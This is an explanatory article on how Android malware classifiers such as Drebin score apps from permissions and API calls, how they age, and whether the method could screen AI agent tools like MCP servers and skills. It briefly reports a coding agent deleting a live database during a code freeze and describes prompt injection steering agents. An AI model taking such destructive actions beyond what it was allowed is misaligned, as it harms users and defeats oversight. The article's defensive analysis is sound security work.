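# Permission and API-call classifiers for Android malware as a model for flagging suspicious tool permissions in AI agents

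## What do an Android app and an AI agent's tool have in common?

Android malware classifiers predict whether an app is malicious before anyone runs it. They rely on static analysis, which examines a program's files without executing them. Since about 2010, researchers have built these classifiers mainly using the access an app's author requests and the sensitive operations in the app's code.

AI agents have since created a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a file reader or a web browser. Users now add tools written by strangers, much as phone owners add apps. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites two crawls of a single marketplace for agent skills, a popular kind of add-on, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. Whether the Android method can help screen these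 add-ons depends on how closely they resemble apps and on what the surrounding system lets them do.

### What an Android app contains

An Android app comes as a single archive file with the suffix .apk. The two parts that matter for malware detection are the compiled code, which the phone executes, and the manifest, a file named AndroidManifest.xml in which the developer lists the app's components and the permissions it requires. A permission is a named right to reach restricted data, such as the user's contacts, or to perform a restricted action, such as recording audio. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* divides permissions mainly by risk. The system grants low-risk ones automatically at installation and asks the user about "dangerous" ones while the app is running.

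An app's code can operate the camera or the phone radio only through an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that the operating system offers to programs. Each use of such a function is an API call. The call `sendTextMessage()` sends a text message, `getDeviceId()` reads an identifier of the phone, and `Runtime.exec()` runs an external command. *DREBIN* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), the standard example of the method, includes all three among the suspicious calls its classifier uses. Several calls can require the same permission, so a list of calls describes an app in finer detail than a list of permissions does. For instance, `sendTextMessage()` and `sendMultipartTextMessage()` both need the permission SEND_SMS. An analyst can recover the calls from the compiled code with a disassembler, a program that turns machine-oriented code back into readable instructions.

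Android Developers' *Application fundamentals* explains that Android gives each app its own Linux user ID at installation. The system then runs the app in a separate process under that ID, a sandbox in which the app can by default reach its own files and little else. When the app's code makes a protected call, the system checks whether the app holds the matching permission. If the developer never declared that permission in the manifest, the call typically fails with a security exception. According to Android Open Source Project's *App security*, Android makes these checks at the lowest possible level so that apps cannot get around them.

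Malware persisted despite enforcement because users can grant a malicious app the permissions it requests. Up to Android 5.1, they granted even the dangerous permissions when they installed the app. Arp and colleagues, writing in that period, observed that many users granted permissions blindly, so the permission system hardly constrained malicious apps in practice. A malware author could declare SEND_SMS, wait for the user to accept, and then send premium-rate text messages at the victim's expense. Such declarations were accurate and hinted that an app might be malicious, which made a classifier worth building.

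### How an agent uses tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a program that carries out the actions the model requests. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical exchange, in which a user asks an agent to write documentation for some source code. The program sends the model the task and a list of available tools, here for reading files, writing files and fetching web pages. The model replies with a structured request to read a particular file. The program makes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next reply. The cycle repeats until the model has written the documentation to a file and reports that it has finished.

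In this example the tools come from two MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. When the protocol's maintainers released a new version in July 2026, its main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. It recommends keeping a human in the loop but does not prescribe a particular form of confirmation.

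An agent skill is simpler to write. It is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a block of labelled fields, the frontmatter, and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The frontmatter must include a name and a description. The agent loads these at startup, the full instructions once a task seems to call for them, and any further files as needed. If the instructions refer to a bundled script, the agent can run it without reading it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the script's output then enters the model's context.

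A skill can therefore cause harm through its code or through the plain-language instructions it contains for the model. Android apps have no real counterpart to those instructions.

The frontmatter may also contain an `allowed-tools` field, which resembles a list of permissions. For example, `allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read` lists the file reader and shell commands that begin with `git` or `jq`. The specification marks the field as experimental and describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run". In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this means that the agent can use them without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill. Anthropic states in its documentation that the field "does not restrict which tools are available", and warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way. Restrictions have to come from elsewhere, such as a `disallowed-tools` field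 or deny rules in the user's settings. Other software may ignore `allowed-tools`. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

Tools also differ in whose privileges they run with. Installing a skill confers no new privilege, according to Pandey and colleagues, but it does give the skill authority to direct the agent. The skill can then use whatever the agent's session already has: the shell, files, network connection and credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). Similarly, the agent program starts an MCP server on the user's own machine as a subprocess, and the two might run with equivalent privileges, according to the Model Context Protocol security page. A remote server runs on its operator's computer and works with what the agent sends it.

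### The likeness and its main limit

For the user, an Android app and an AI agent's tool are closely alike. Each is a package that a stranger wrote and put in a public store or registry. It can reach private data or the network, and the user has to decide at installation whether to trust it, usually without reading the code.

| | Android app | Local MCP server | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user installs | An archive with a manifest and compiled code | A program that offers tools | A folder with SKILL.md and often scripts |
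| Where the author states access | Permissions in the manifest | No permission list; optional hints about each tool | Optional `allowed-tools` field |
| Privileges at run time | The app's own user ID, plus granted permissions | Usually those of the agent program | Those of the agent's session |
| Result of undeclared access | The system refuses the call | The protocol does not prevent it | The format does not prevent it |

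Users do not grant trust to apps and agent tools at exactly the same point. Since Android 6.0, users have granted dangerous permissions while an app runs rather than when they install it, according to the Android Open Source Project. Agent programs also often ask for confirmation before risky actions. But approving a skill can allow more than approving an app permission. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in which the user approves a description, and the skill can then direct any action open to the agent in every later session. Because the approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to a fixed version of its contents, it still applies after someone changes the instructions.

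The larger difference is that Android blocks access an app has not declared, while most agent tools inherit the access of the session or host that runs them.

This changes how useful a declaration is as evidence. Declared permissions are the access that an author lists in the manifest or an equivalent field. Used permissions are the access that the code or instructions call on, declared or not. The difference between them is the permission gap. On Android, the gap is usually over-declaration, in which the author requests access that the app does not use. Under-declaration, in which the app tries to use access that the author did not declare, normally ends in a failed call. Arp and colleagues regard a protected call without its permission as a possible sign of a root exploit, an attack that takes control of the whole system. In a skill, under-declaration needs no exploit. An author who leaves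 `allowed-tools` empty can still direct the agent to the shell, and may have left the field empty only out of haste. Pandey and colleagues also found no software-checkable way to declare the reading of credentials or environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep secret keys.

MCP servers offer even less to compare. Developers can attach hints to a server's tools, for example that a tool only reads data. But the protocol's maintainers stress in a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that agent programs must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

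None of this is inherent in agents. ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI closed in 2024, confined each plugin to the operations in its manifest and ran its code on the provider's servers. Li and colleagues consider it the only widely deployed extension mechanism for language models whose manifest set binding limits. The restrictions on skills also vary by deployment. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code unless the user turns on its isolation modes. The damage a suspicious skill could do therefore depends partly on the machine it runs on and can't be determined from the package alone.

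### Malicious, over-privileged or misused

People who ask whether a tool is "safe" may be asking whether it is malicious, whether it is over-privileged, or whether the agent is using it wrongly now.

Malice depends on what the tool's author intends. Li and colleagues cite a campaign that harvested login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines throughout July 2026. Its skills were installed more than 1.7 million times before it was disrupted. A tool is over-privileged if it has more access than its function or task needs. A text formatter that can read every file on the disk is over-privileged even if its author is honest.

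Many agent skills have far-reaching capabilities without appearing malicious. Pandey and colleagues ran 6,309 skills through a scanner that scores signs of malice separately from exposure, a measure of how far a skill's capabilities reach. A capability is a class of action that a skill makes available, such as shell execution or network access. The scanner classified 338 skills (5.4%) as suspicious or malicious. It rated 1,621 as having high or critical exposure, and 1,306 of those had a benign verdict. Language models produced the verdicts, and the researchers acknowledge an interest in the scanner, since three of the five are affiliated with Metano Labs, which built and operates it. However, people who read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full found no missed threats. High exposure also doesn't necessarily mean over-privilege, because a skill that deploys software to a server may need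 a shell, network access and credentials to do its job.

An agent can misuse a tool that is neither malicious nor over-privileged, because misuse depends on what the agent is doing at the time. Bühler and colleagues describe how a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. The agent had access to the database and misinterpreted empty inputs. An attacker can cause the same kind of failure through prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that steers it away from the user's task. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control, even when strictly enforced, cannot stop an attack that stays within the permitted access.

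### How to count a detector's errors

Drebin's published results measure only how well it identifies malicious apps. Arp and colleagues tested the classifier on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps. They report that it detected 94% of the malware and raised false alarms on 1% of the benign apps. The following counts are rounded and apply those rates to the whole collection.

| | Malicious apps | Benign apps | Total |
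|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 5,226 | 1,235 | 6,461 |
| Not flagged | 334 | 122,218 | 122,552 |
| Total | 5,560 | 123,453 | 129,013 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags (5,226 of 5,560, or 94%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags (1,235 of 123,453, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious (5,226 of 6,461, or about 81%). The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious (5,560 of 129,013, or 4.3%).

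About 19% of the alarms in this collection are therefore false, even though the false-positive rate is 1%. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, so adding more benign apps of the same kind would leave both unchanged. Precision would fall, because it is calculated from both columns.

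## How does a Drebin-style classifier turn an app into a verdict?

Drebin lists the features it finds in an app, looks up a weight for each one and adds the weights together. If the total exceeds a threshold, it flags the app as malicious. A learning algorithm sets the weights beforehand, using a large collection of labelled apps.

The design is more than a decade old, but researchers still use it. *DRMD* (2025) treats it as a basic benchmark because it is simple, and *Don't Trust Us* (2026) trained it on nearly 39,000 apps from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

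### Earlier detectors

Kirin, a tool from 2009, compared an app's requested permissions with hand-written rules. A rule might reject any app that asks for the user's location, network access and the right to start when the phone boots. These rules are easy to understand, but somebody has to think of them first. Arp and colleagues point out that hand-written patterns often don't exist yet for new malware.

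Other researchers still used permissions but replaced the rules with statistics. In 2012, *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, by Peng, Gates and colleagues, proposed a risk score that would let users compare apps, instead of a separate technical warning about each one.

Arp and colleagues tested a version of this permission-only approach that used the same type of learning algorithm as Drebin. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected at most half of the malware, while Drebin detected 94%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from Drebin's additional features.

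### The eight feature sets

Arp and colleagues wanted Drebin to run on a phone, so they chose features that a program can extract in one pass over an app's manifest and disassembled code. Every feature is a string of text, such as the name of a permission or a function.

Two of the sets use Android terms. An app consists of components: the screens a user sees, services that run in the background, stores of shared data, and receivers that react to events. Components communicate through intents, messages that announce an event or request an action. A developer can list the intents a component should receive in the manifest.

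The first four sets in the table come from the manifest and the other four from the code. The counts are from *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016), which used the same collection of apps.

| Feature set | Example | Reason for including it | Distinct strings |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hardware components | `android.hardware.telephony` | Some combinations suggest harm: with GPS and a network connection, an app can report the user's location | 4,513 |
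| Requested permissions | `SEND_SMS` | Malware requests certain permissions more often than benign apps do | 3,812 |
| App components | The name of a background service | Variants of the same malware often reuse names | 218,951 |
| Filtered intents | `BOOT_COMPLETED` | Malware often waits for a system event, such as a restart, before it acts | 6,379 |
| Restricted API calls | `sendTextMessage()` | Calls that need a permission show in more detail what the app can do | 733 |
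| Used permissions | `SEND_SMS`, if the code also calls a function that needs it | This gives a more general view of behaviour than the separate calls do | 70 |
| Suspicious API calls | `Runtime.exec()` | These calls reach sensitive data or resources and are frequent in malware | 315 |
| Network addresses | The hostname of a server | Several malware samples may contact the same server for commands or to deliver stolen data | 310,447 |

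Drebin's "used permissions" set contains only permissions that the app both declares and uses. If the app makes a protected call without declaring the permission, Drebin lists the call among the restricted API calls but does not list the permission as used.

The suspicious calls also include functions that malware authors use to conceal code, such as `Cipher.getInstance()`, which gives access to encryption. Drebin can't read code that the app decrypts later, but it can record that the app contains the means to decrypt it.

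### From strings to a vector

Drebin converts each app into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, so that a learning algorithm can process it. The list has one position for every distinct string in the collection, which holds 1 if the app contains that string and 0 if not. If the only possible features were Wi-Fi hardware, telephony hardware, `SEND_SMS` and `DELETE_PACKAGES`, in that order, an app with only the second and third would become (0, 1, 1, 0).

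The real vector has about 545,000 positions. Drebin first adds a prefix to each string to show which set it came from, so `SEND_SMS` as a requested permission and `SEND_SMS` as a used permission occupy different positions and can receive different weights.

Most positions in an app's feature vector are empty. Grosse and colleagues counted an average of 48 features per app and 62 per malicious app, so the average app fills fewer than one position in ten thousand. Drebin stores only the features that are present, which keeps the calculation small enough to run on a phone.

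The vector is long mostly because Drebin collects every string. Component names and network addresses make up about 97% of the positions. Developers choose these strings freely, and many appear in only one app. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) tested how many features the classifier needs. They rebuilt Drebin on a close reconstruction of its original data, which gave them 389,957 features, and then cut these to 296. Recall fell from 93.3% to 89.4%, while precision rose from 95.5% to 97.8%.

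*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) notes that the training apps also determine which positions exist in the feature vector. If a new app contacts a server that no training app contacted, that address has no position or weight, so it adds nothing to the score even if the server is dangerous.

### How training sets the weights

Drebin uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which treats each app as a point and looks for a boundary between two groups of points. If apps had only two features, the boundary would be a straight line. With 545,000 features, it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in a space with that many dimensions. The SVM looks for the hyperplane with the widest gap, or margin, between the two groups.

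The algorithm is trained on apps already labelled malicious or benign. Arp and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it, and they removed adware because it falls between malware and benign software.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, a later paper that shares two authors with Drebin, give the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

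½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), where f(x) = w · x + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and f(x) is the score of app x. The label yᵢ is +1 if training app i is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The sum is over all the training apps.

The second term, the hinge loss, penalises scores that are wrong or too close to the boundary. A malicious app that scores 1 or more adds nothing to it, and neither does a benign app that scores −1 or less. A malicious app that scores 0.4 is on the correct side but close to the boundary, so it adds 0.6. One that scores −0.5 is on the wrong side and adds 1.5.

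The first term controls the width of the margin, which is 2/‖w‖. Since ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, smaller weights give a wider margin. A wide margin makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. A larger constant C puts more emphasis on the training errors and less on the margin. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) runs Drebin with C = 1 and cites several earlier studies to support that value.

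Because training penalizes the sum of the squared weights, it spreads weight across features that tend to occur together, which matters when reading the weights. Suppose two features always occur together. A weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second gives every app the same score as a weight of 0.5 on each, but the squares add up to 1 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second.

A feature's weight doesn't measure how dangerous the feature is on its own. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) examines a malicious app scored by the linear SVM. The app's permission to receive text messages, `RECEIVE_SMS`, lowered its score, although 38% of the malicious apps in the data had this permission and only 2.4% of the benign ones did. Other features of the app, including `SEND_SMS` and the intent that announces an incoming message, raised the score.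 These related features probably already accounted for the suspicion, so the algorithm gave `RECEIVE_SMS` a negative weight to correct the total.

You also can't infer the sign of a feature's weight from the name of its feature set. Drebin classes `getSystemService` as a "suspicious" call, but it appeared in 97.7% of the benign apps and 17.3% of the malicious apps that Daoudi and colleagues collected from 2019. A model trained on that call alone tends to associate it with benign apps.

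The algorithm will use any string that separates malicious apps from benign ones, whether or not it relates to harm. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, trained Drebin and two other classifiers on malicious and benign apps from different years. The models relied on features that reflected an app's age instead of malicious behaviour.

### From weights to a score

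Once training is complete, scoring an app is simple. An absent feature has the value 0 and drops out, so the score is the sum of the weights of the features that are present:

f(x) = Σ wₛ, for every feature s in app x

Drebin classifies the app as malicious if f(x) > t, where t is the threshold. (Demontis and colleagues add a constant b to the score and use 0 as the cut-off. Apart from exact ties, the two rules are the same when b = −t.) The score f(x) is not a probability. Raising t reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more malware.

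Training takes place on a separate computer. The phone needs only the finished model, a download of about 280 kilobytes.

The FakeInstaller family shows how the sum works. A malware family is a group of malicious apps that share code or behaviour, and this one was the largest in Drebin's collection, with 925 samples. Its members hide inside repackaged copies of popular apps. During installation they send expensive text messages to premium services that belong to the malware's authors. Arp and colleagues published the five features that contributed most to detecting the family:

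| Feature | Feature set | Average weight | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| `sendSMS` | Suspicious API calls | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| `SEND_SMS` | Requested permissions | 0.84 | 1.96 |
| `android.hardware.telephony` | Hardware components | 0.57 | 2.53 |
| `sendTextMessage` | Restricted API calls | 0.52 | 3.05 |
| `READ_PHONE_STATE` | Requested permissions | 0.50 | 3.55 |

Suppose the threshold were 2, a value invented for this example. An app with only these five features would score 3.55, and Drebin would flag it. An app with only the telephony hardware and `READ_PHONE_STATE` would score 1.07 and pass. The first app would also pass if it had other features whose weights totaled −1.55 or less.

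The weights are averages for a malware family, so the example shows the arithmetic but doesn't reproduce a real app's score. A single linear model has one weight for each feature, but the published average for `READ_PHONE_STATE` is 0.50 for the FakeInstaller family, 0.54 for DroidKungFu and 0.55 for GingerMaster. A real FakeInstaller app would also have many more than five features, some with negative weights.

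Four of the five features concern text messages, and they supply 3.05 of the 3.55 points. They are hardly independent evidence. An app needs the `SEND_SMS` permission before it can call `sendTextMessage`, and the telephony feature enters the manifest automatically when an app requests permission to use text messages. Much of the total therefore reflects a single ability that Drebin recorded in several places.

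The same method can detect malware that works quite differently. DroidKungFu tries to take control of the whole phone and steal data. Its feature with the largest average weight, 2.02, is an intent that starts a malicious service in the background. `system/bin/su`, a reference to the program that grants full control of the system, has an average weight of 1.30. `READ_PHONE_STATE` is the only feature in the top five for both families.

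### The explanation shown to the user

Because the score is a sum of feature weights, Drebin can explain a verdict by listing the features that added most to it. It keeps track of the highest weights as it adds them up, then inserts the corresponding features into sentence templates. For FakeInstaller, the results include "App uses suspicious API call sendSMS" and "App uses hardware feature telephony". Common malware features, including `SEND_SMS`, have individually written descriptions. The user also sees a score indicating the confidence of the detection.

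Arp and colleagues give the example of an app from the GoldDream family, which requested 16 permissions at installation. Drebin generated an explanation that the app communicated with an external server and sent text messages, instead of repeating the list of permissions.

The top features in these lists show which feature sets matter most. Arp and colleagues extracted the top five for each of the 20 largest malware families. Requested permissions appeared for all 20 families, suspicious API calls for 15, network addresses for 10, and used permissions for only one.

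These explanations are accurate in that they list weights the classifier actually used, but a short list can leave out most of the calculation. Daoudi and colleagues found that each malicious app had between four and more than a hundred features with positive weights. They object that a raw weight does not show how much a feature contributed compared with all the others.

Melis and colleagues expressed each feature's contribution as a share of all contributions, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the score. The five largest accounted for about 67% of the total in one app but only about 12% in a malicious app from the Plankton family, where a list of five would have omitted most of the basis for the verdict. Drebin's list also leaves out the features that lowered the score.

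Apps from the same family don't always receive the same explanation, either. Daoudi and colleagues found 48 different features among the top-five lists of 98 FakeInstaller apps. The lists for other families were more consistent.

### What a sum of weights leaves out

The classifier adds up the weights of an app's features, so a feature has the same effect on the score of every app that has it. If `SEND_SMS` has a weight of 0.84, it adds 0.84 to the score of both a messaging app and a torch app.

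Arp and colleagues would have preferred logical rules requiring certain features to occur together, but such rules are hard to infer from data, so they compromised on a linear model. This model can respond to two features together if neither weight exceeds the threshold but their sum does. However, any other feature with the same weight could replace either one. The pair has no weight of its own unless the designers make it a separate feature. Drebin does this with used permissions, each of which combines a declaration in the manifest with a matching call in the code. These features give the classifier some information about the permission gap.

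*From Signals to Behaviors* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious app for which this limitation mattered. The app looked like a mobile banking app with a login screen, but in the background it read incoming text messages and forwarded them to a remote server. Drebin missed it, even though the researchers had retrained the classifier on 30,000 apps from 2021 to 2023. According to the paper, features for text messages and network access are each common in benign apps, and the malicious combination was rare in the training data.

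A feature for the pair might have helped, but it would still have missed the central fact that the contents of the messages went to the server. Drebin's strings show that an app contains certain functions, but not whether data passes from one to another, how often a function runs, or whether the user pressed a button to start it.

Adding up weights can also miss malware that has only a few suspicious features. Apps in the Gappusin family, for example, mainly download other malicious apps and do little harm themselves. Drebin often extracted features that matched the family, including the name of its server, but they were too few to bring the score above the threshold.

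More flexible models can correct some of these errors. In a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, the effect of one feature can depend on which others are present. Melis and colleagues describe a benign app that the linear SVM flagged, with `SEND_SMS` as the largest contribution. A random forest using the same features classified the app correctly. This is a single case, and even a more flexible model can't use information that the features don't contain.

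Drebin also has no feature for an app's stated purpose, so it can only pick up indirect signs of purpose from other strings. Sending a text message is normal when the user of a messaging app presses "send", but harmful when a game does it secretly at the user's expense, and both apps may need the same permission and the same call.

Drebin is more likely to wrongly flag benign apps that need a lot of access. Song and colleagues collected 270 benign apps that each declared at least nine dangerous permissions. Drebin flagged 65.2% of them, compared with 3.3% of a more ordinary set of recent benign apps. The researchers chose the 270 to be difficult, so the figure isn't typical, but backup and security tools often need this much access.

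Arp and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem in Drebin's false alarms. Most of the benign apps it wrongly flagged used text messages and accessed sensitive data, and they often showed few signs of benign behaviour to offset this. The researchers' solution was to have Drebin explain its verdicts so that users could decide whether an app needed those functions. This leaves that judgement to users who, the researchers themselves said, tended to grant permissions blindly.

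## How well does it separate malware from benign apps, and for how long?

Drebin separates malware from benign apps well when both come from the same period as its training data. Without retraining, it misses about half of the malware that appears over the next two years. The types of feature it uses have remained useful for much longer than any one set of weights.

### The original test

Arp and colleagues collected 131,611 apps between August 2010 and October 2012. Almost three-quarters came from the Google Play Store, and the rest from Chinese and Russian markets, malware forums, security blogs and similar sources. They labeled the apps using ten antivirus scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many scanners. An app counted as malware only if at least two of the ten flagged it, so a single scanner's mistake could not put a benign app in the malware set.

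They split this collection at random ten times, each time training Drebin on 66% of the apps and testing it on 33%. The 94% recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the average of the ten runs. At the same false-positive rate, three earlier static methods detected between 10% and 50% of the malware: Kirin, a similar method called RCP that also considers only some of an app's permissions, and the permission-only classifier adapted from Peng and colleagues.

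Arp and colleagues considered a 1% false-positive rate acceptable because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, which works out to about 0.4 false alarms per phone. An app store that scans every upload would see far more.

Drebin also detected more malware than nine of the ten antivirus scanners. The best scanner found 96.4% and the worst 4%. This comparison is partly circular, because the same scanners had supplied the labels. If all ten missed a malicious app, it was labeled benign, and flagging it would have counted as a false positive for Drebin. The scanners' false-positive rates, between 0% and 0.3%, were lower than Drebin's, but an app that two of them flagged could not be labeled benign, so it could not count as a false positive.

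Drebin detected more than 90% of the samples in all of the 20 largest malware families except Gappusin, the family of downloaders described earlier. Most of its false alarms came from benign apps that use text messages.

To test Drebin on families it had never seen, Arp and colleagues removed one family at a time from the training data, retrained the classifier, and measured how much of that family it detected. Drebin had difficulty detecting these families because the training data contained no patterns specific to them. When the researchers put ten randomly chosen samples back, average detection rose by more than 25 percent, and Drebin detected three families perfectly. Ten samples could be enough because members of a family are often the same code repackaged with slight changes.

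### Why random splits flatter the result

The experiment with missing families shows the problem with a random split, which puts almost every family of any size in both the training and test parts. A family with ten members has only about a one in 59,000 chance of landing entirely in the test part, and the 20 largest families supplied more than four-fifths of Drebin's malware. Drebin's main result therefore mostly measures how well it recognises new copies of malware it was trained on.

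A deployed detector has to classify new malware families before anyone has labelled a sample of them. A random split can also train the classifier on apps from October 2012 and test it on apps from 2010. The classifier may then have learned names, server addresses and programming habits that no detector could have learned in 2010.

In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. This is a reasonable way to estimate performance if future apps resemble past ones, but malware often changes over time. Researchers call this change concept drift, and it can occur even if no attacker is trying to evade the classifier.

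### TESSERACT's rules for a fair test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, made two general objections to published results on Android malware. One is that many tests allow training on the future. The other is that many use unrealistic proportions of malware. They proposed three rules:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates.
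- The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in the real world.

Unless the malware and benign apps date from the same period, a classifier can succeed by recognising an app's age. For instance, if all the malware predates a new Android function, any app that calls the function looks benign. Mismatched dates can also make a classifier look worse than it is. They raised Drebin's score in the original study but lowered it in a later, larger one.

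To set a realistic share of malware, Pendlebury and colleagues compared several estimates, which ranged from 6% to 18.8% of Android apps, and settled on 10%. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For Drebin's original test, 94% recall and 1% false positives give an F1 of about 0.87, based on the rounded counts given earlier.

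F1 depends on how common malware is in the test set, because it includes precision. Pendlebury and colleagues trained one version of Drebin on data that was 90% malware. Its F1 was 0.45 on later apps, 10% of which were malicious. When they discarded benign test apps until 90% of the test set was malware, F1 rose to 0.94 because the same classifier had far fewer benign apps to flag by mistake.

This objection applies more to some other detectors than to Drebin. The best published result for MaMaDroid, a detector based on sequences of function calls, came from data that was 86% malware. Drebin's original test set was only 4.3% malware, so its class ratio did not inflate the result, but its random splits did break the rule about time.

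The researchers also wanted a single number for performance over a long test. They calculate F1 separately for each month and then take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the Area Under Time (AUT):

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

N is the number of months and f(k) is the score in month k. The formula averages the scores in each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. If F1 were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the pairs would average 0.7 and 0.5, and the AUT would be 0.6. A classifier with a perfect score every month would have an AUT of 1.

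### How quickly an unchanged classifier ages

Pendlebury and colleagues applied these rules to 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive that records a date for each app. Ten-fold cross-validation on this collection, which ignores the dates, gave Drebin an F1 of 0.91. When they trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, its AUT over those 24 months was 0.58.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the test to four years in a longer follow-up, also titled *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They again trained only on apps from 2014, and compared the linear SVM with a neural network that used the same features. In cross-validation, the SVM scored 0.85 and the network 0.84. The table shows the AUT for each later year.

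| Test year | Drebin (linear SVM) | Neural network, same features |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the earlier study, the neural network had seemed to age more slowly than Drebin, with an AUT of 0.64 over two years compared with 0.58. Over four years the difference disappeared, with AUTs of 0.49 and 0.50. A more flexible model didn't solve the problem in this case, which suggests the cause is the features or the training data.

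Most of the loss came from missed malware. During the first two years of Kan and colleagues' test, Drebin's precision averaged 0.85, but its recall only 0.49. Precision fell noticeably only after that. An operator who checks only the alarms could therefore overlook the decline for a long time, since most alarms would still be correct while more and more malware went undetected.

The features help explain why. Daoudi and colleagues found that component names and network addresses still made up 89% to 94% of the distinct features in apps from 2017 to 2019. Such a string can identify one malware family very well but be useless for the next, which uses different names and servers. Another possible cause, according to Pendlebury and colleagues, is that a linear SVM tends to rely heavily on a few features that worked best on the training data and may later become obsolete.

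Even these time-ordered tests leave out some difficult cases that a working detector has to classify. Both *TESSERACT* studies counted an app as benign if no VirusTotal scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They excluded the apps in between, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo at the time of the first study and 9% at the time of the second.

### What retraining costs

Arp and colleagues had recommended frequent retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much it helps and how many labels it needs. In the version that needed the most labels, they labelled every new app each month and added it to the training data. In other versions, they used active learning, labelling only the apps whose scores were least certain.

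| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over 24 months | Drebin's AUT (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 |

Labelling 1% of the samples, about 30 a month, achieved more than half of the possible improvement, and labelling 10% achieved about nine-tenths. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% would take about nine days of work over two years, and labelling everything would take about 900 days.

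Letting the classifier withhold a verdict when its confidence was low raised the AUT to 0.717 without new labels, but it left 10,283 apps in quarantine for someone to inspect.

Retraining may help less in practice than it did in the experiment. Antivirus scanners sometimes change their verdict on an app, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that VirusTotal's results take about a year to stabilise, so they chose apps old enough for this to have happened. A company that retrains every month has to pay experts to examine the newest apps or rely on fresh verdicts, some of which will turn out to be wrong.

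### Do the features still work on newer apps?

*TESSERACT* shows that a trained model performs worse over time, but not that permissions, API calls and the other feature sets have stopped being useful. Daoudi and colleagues tested whether the features were still useful by training a new Drebin model for each of three later years. Each year's data contained 15,892 malicious apps and between about 175,000 and 297,000 benign ones. They trained each model on 80% of that year's apps and tested it on the other 20%. F1 was 0.928 for 2017, 0.925 for 2018 and 0.979 for 2019.

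These scores are close to the F1 of 0.944 on a reconstruction of Drebin's original data, and the 2019 score is higher. The same types of feature could still separate malware from benign apps seven years later, once the classifier had new examples. But the tests mixed apps from the whole year, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform the next year. The researchers required at least six scanners to agree that an app was malicious, which probably removed many borderline cases.

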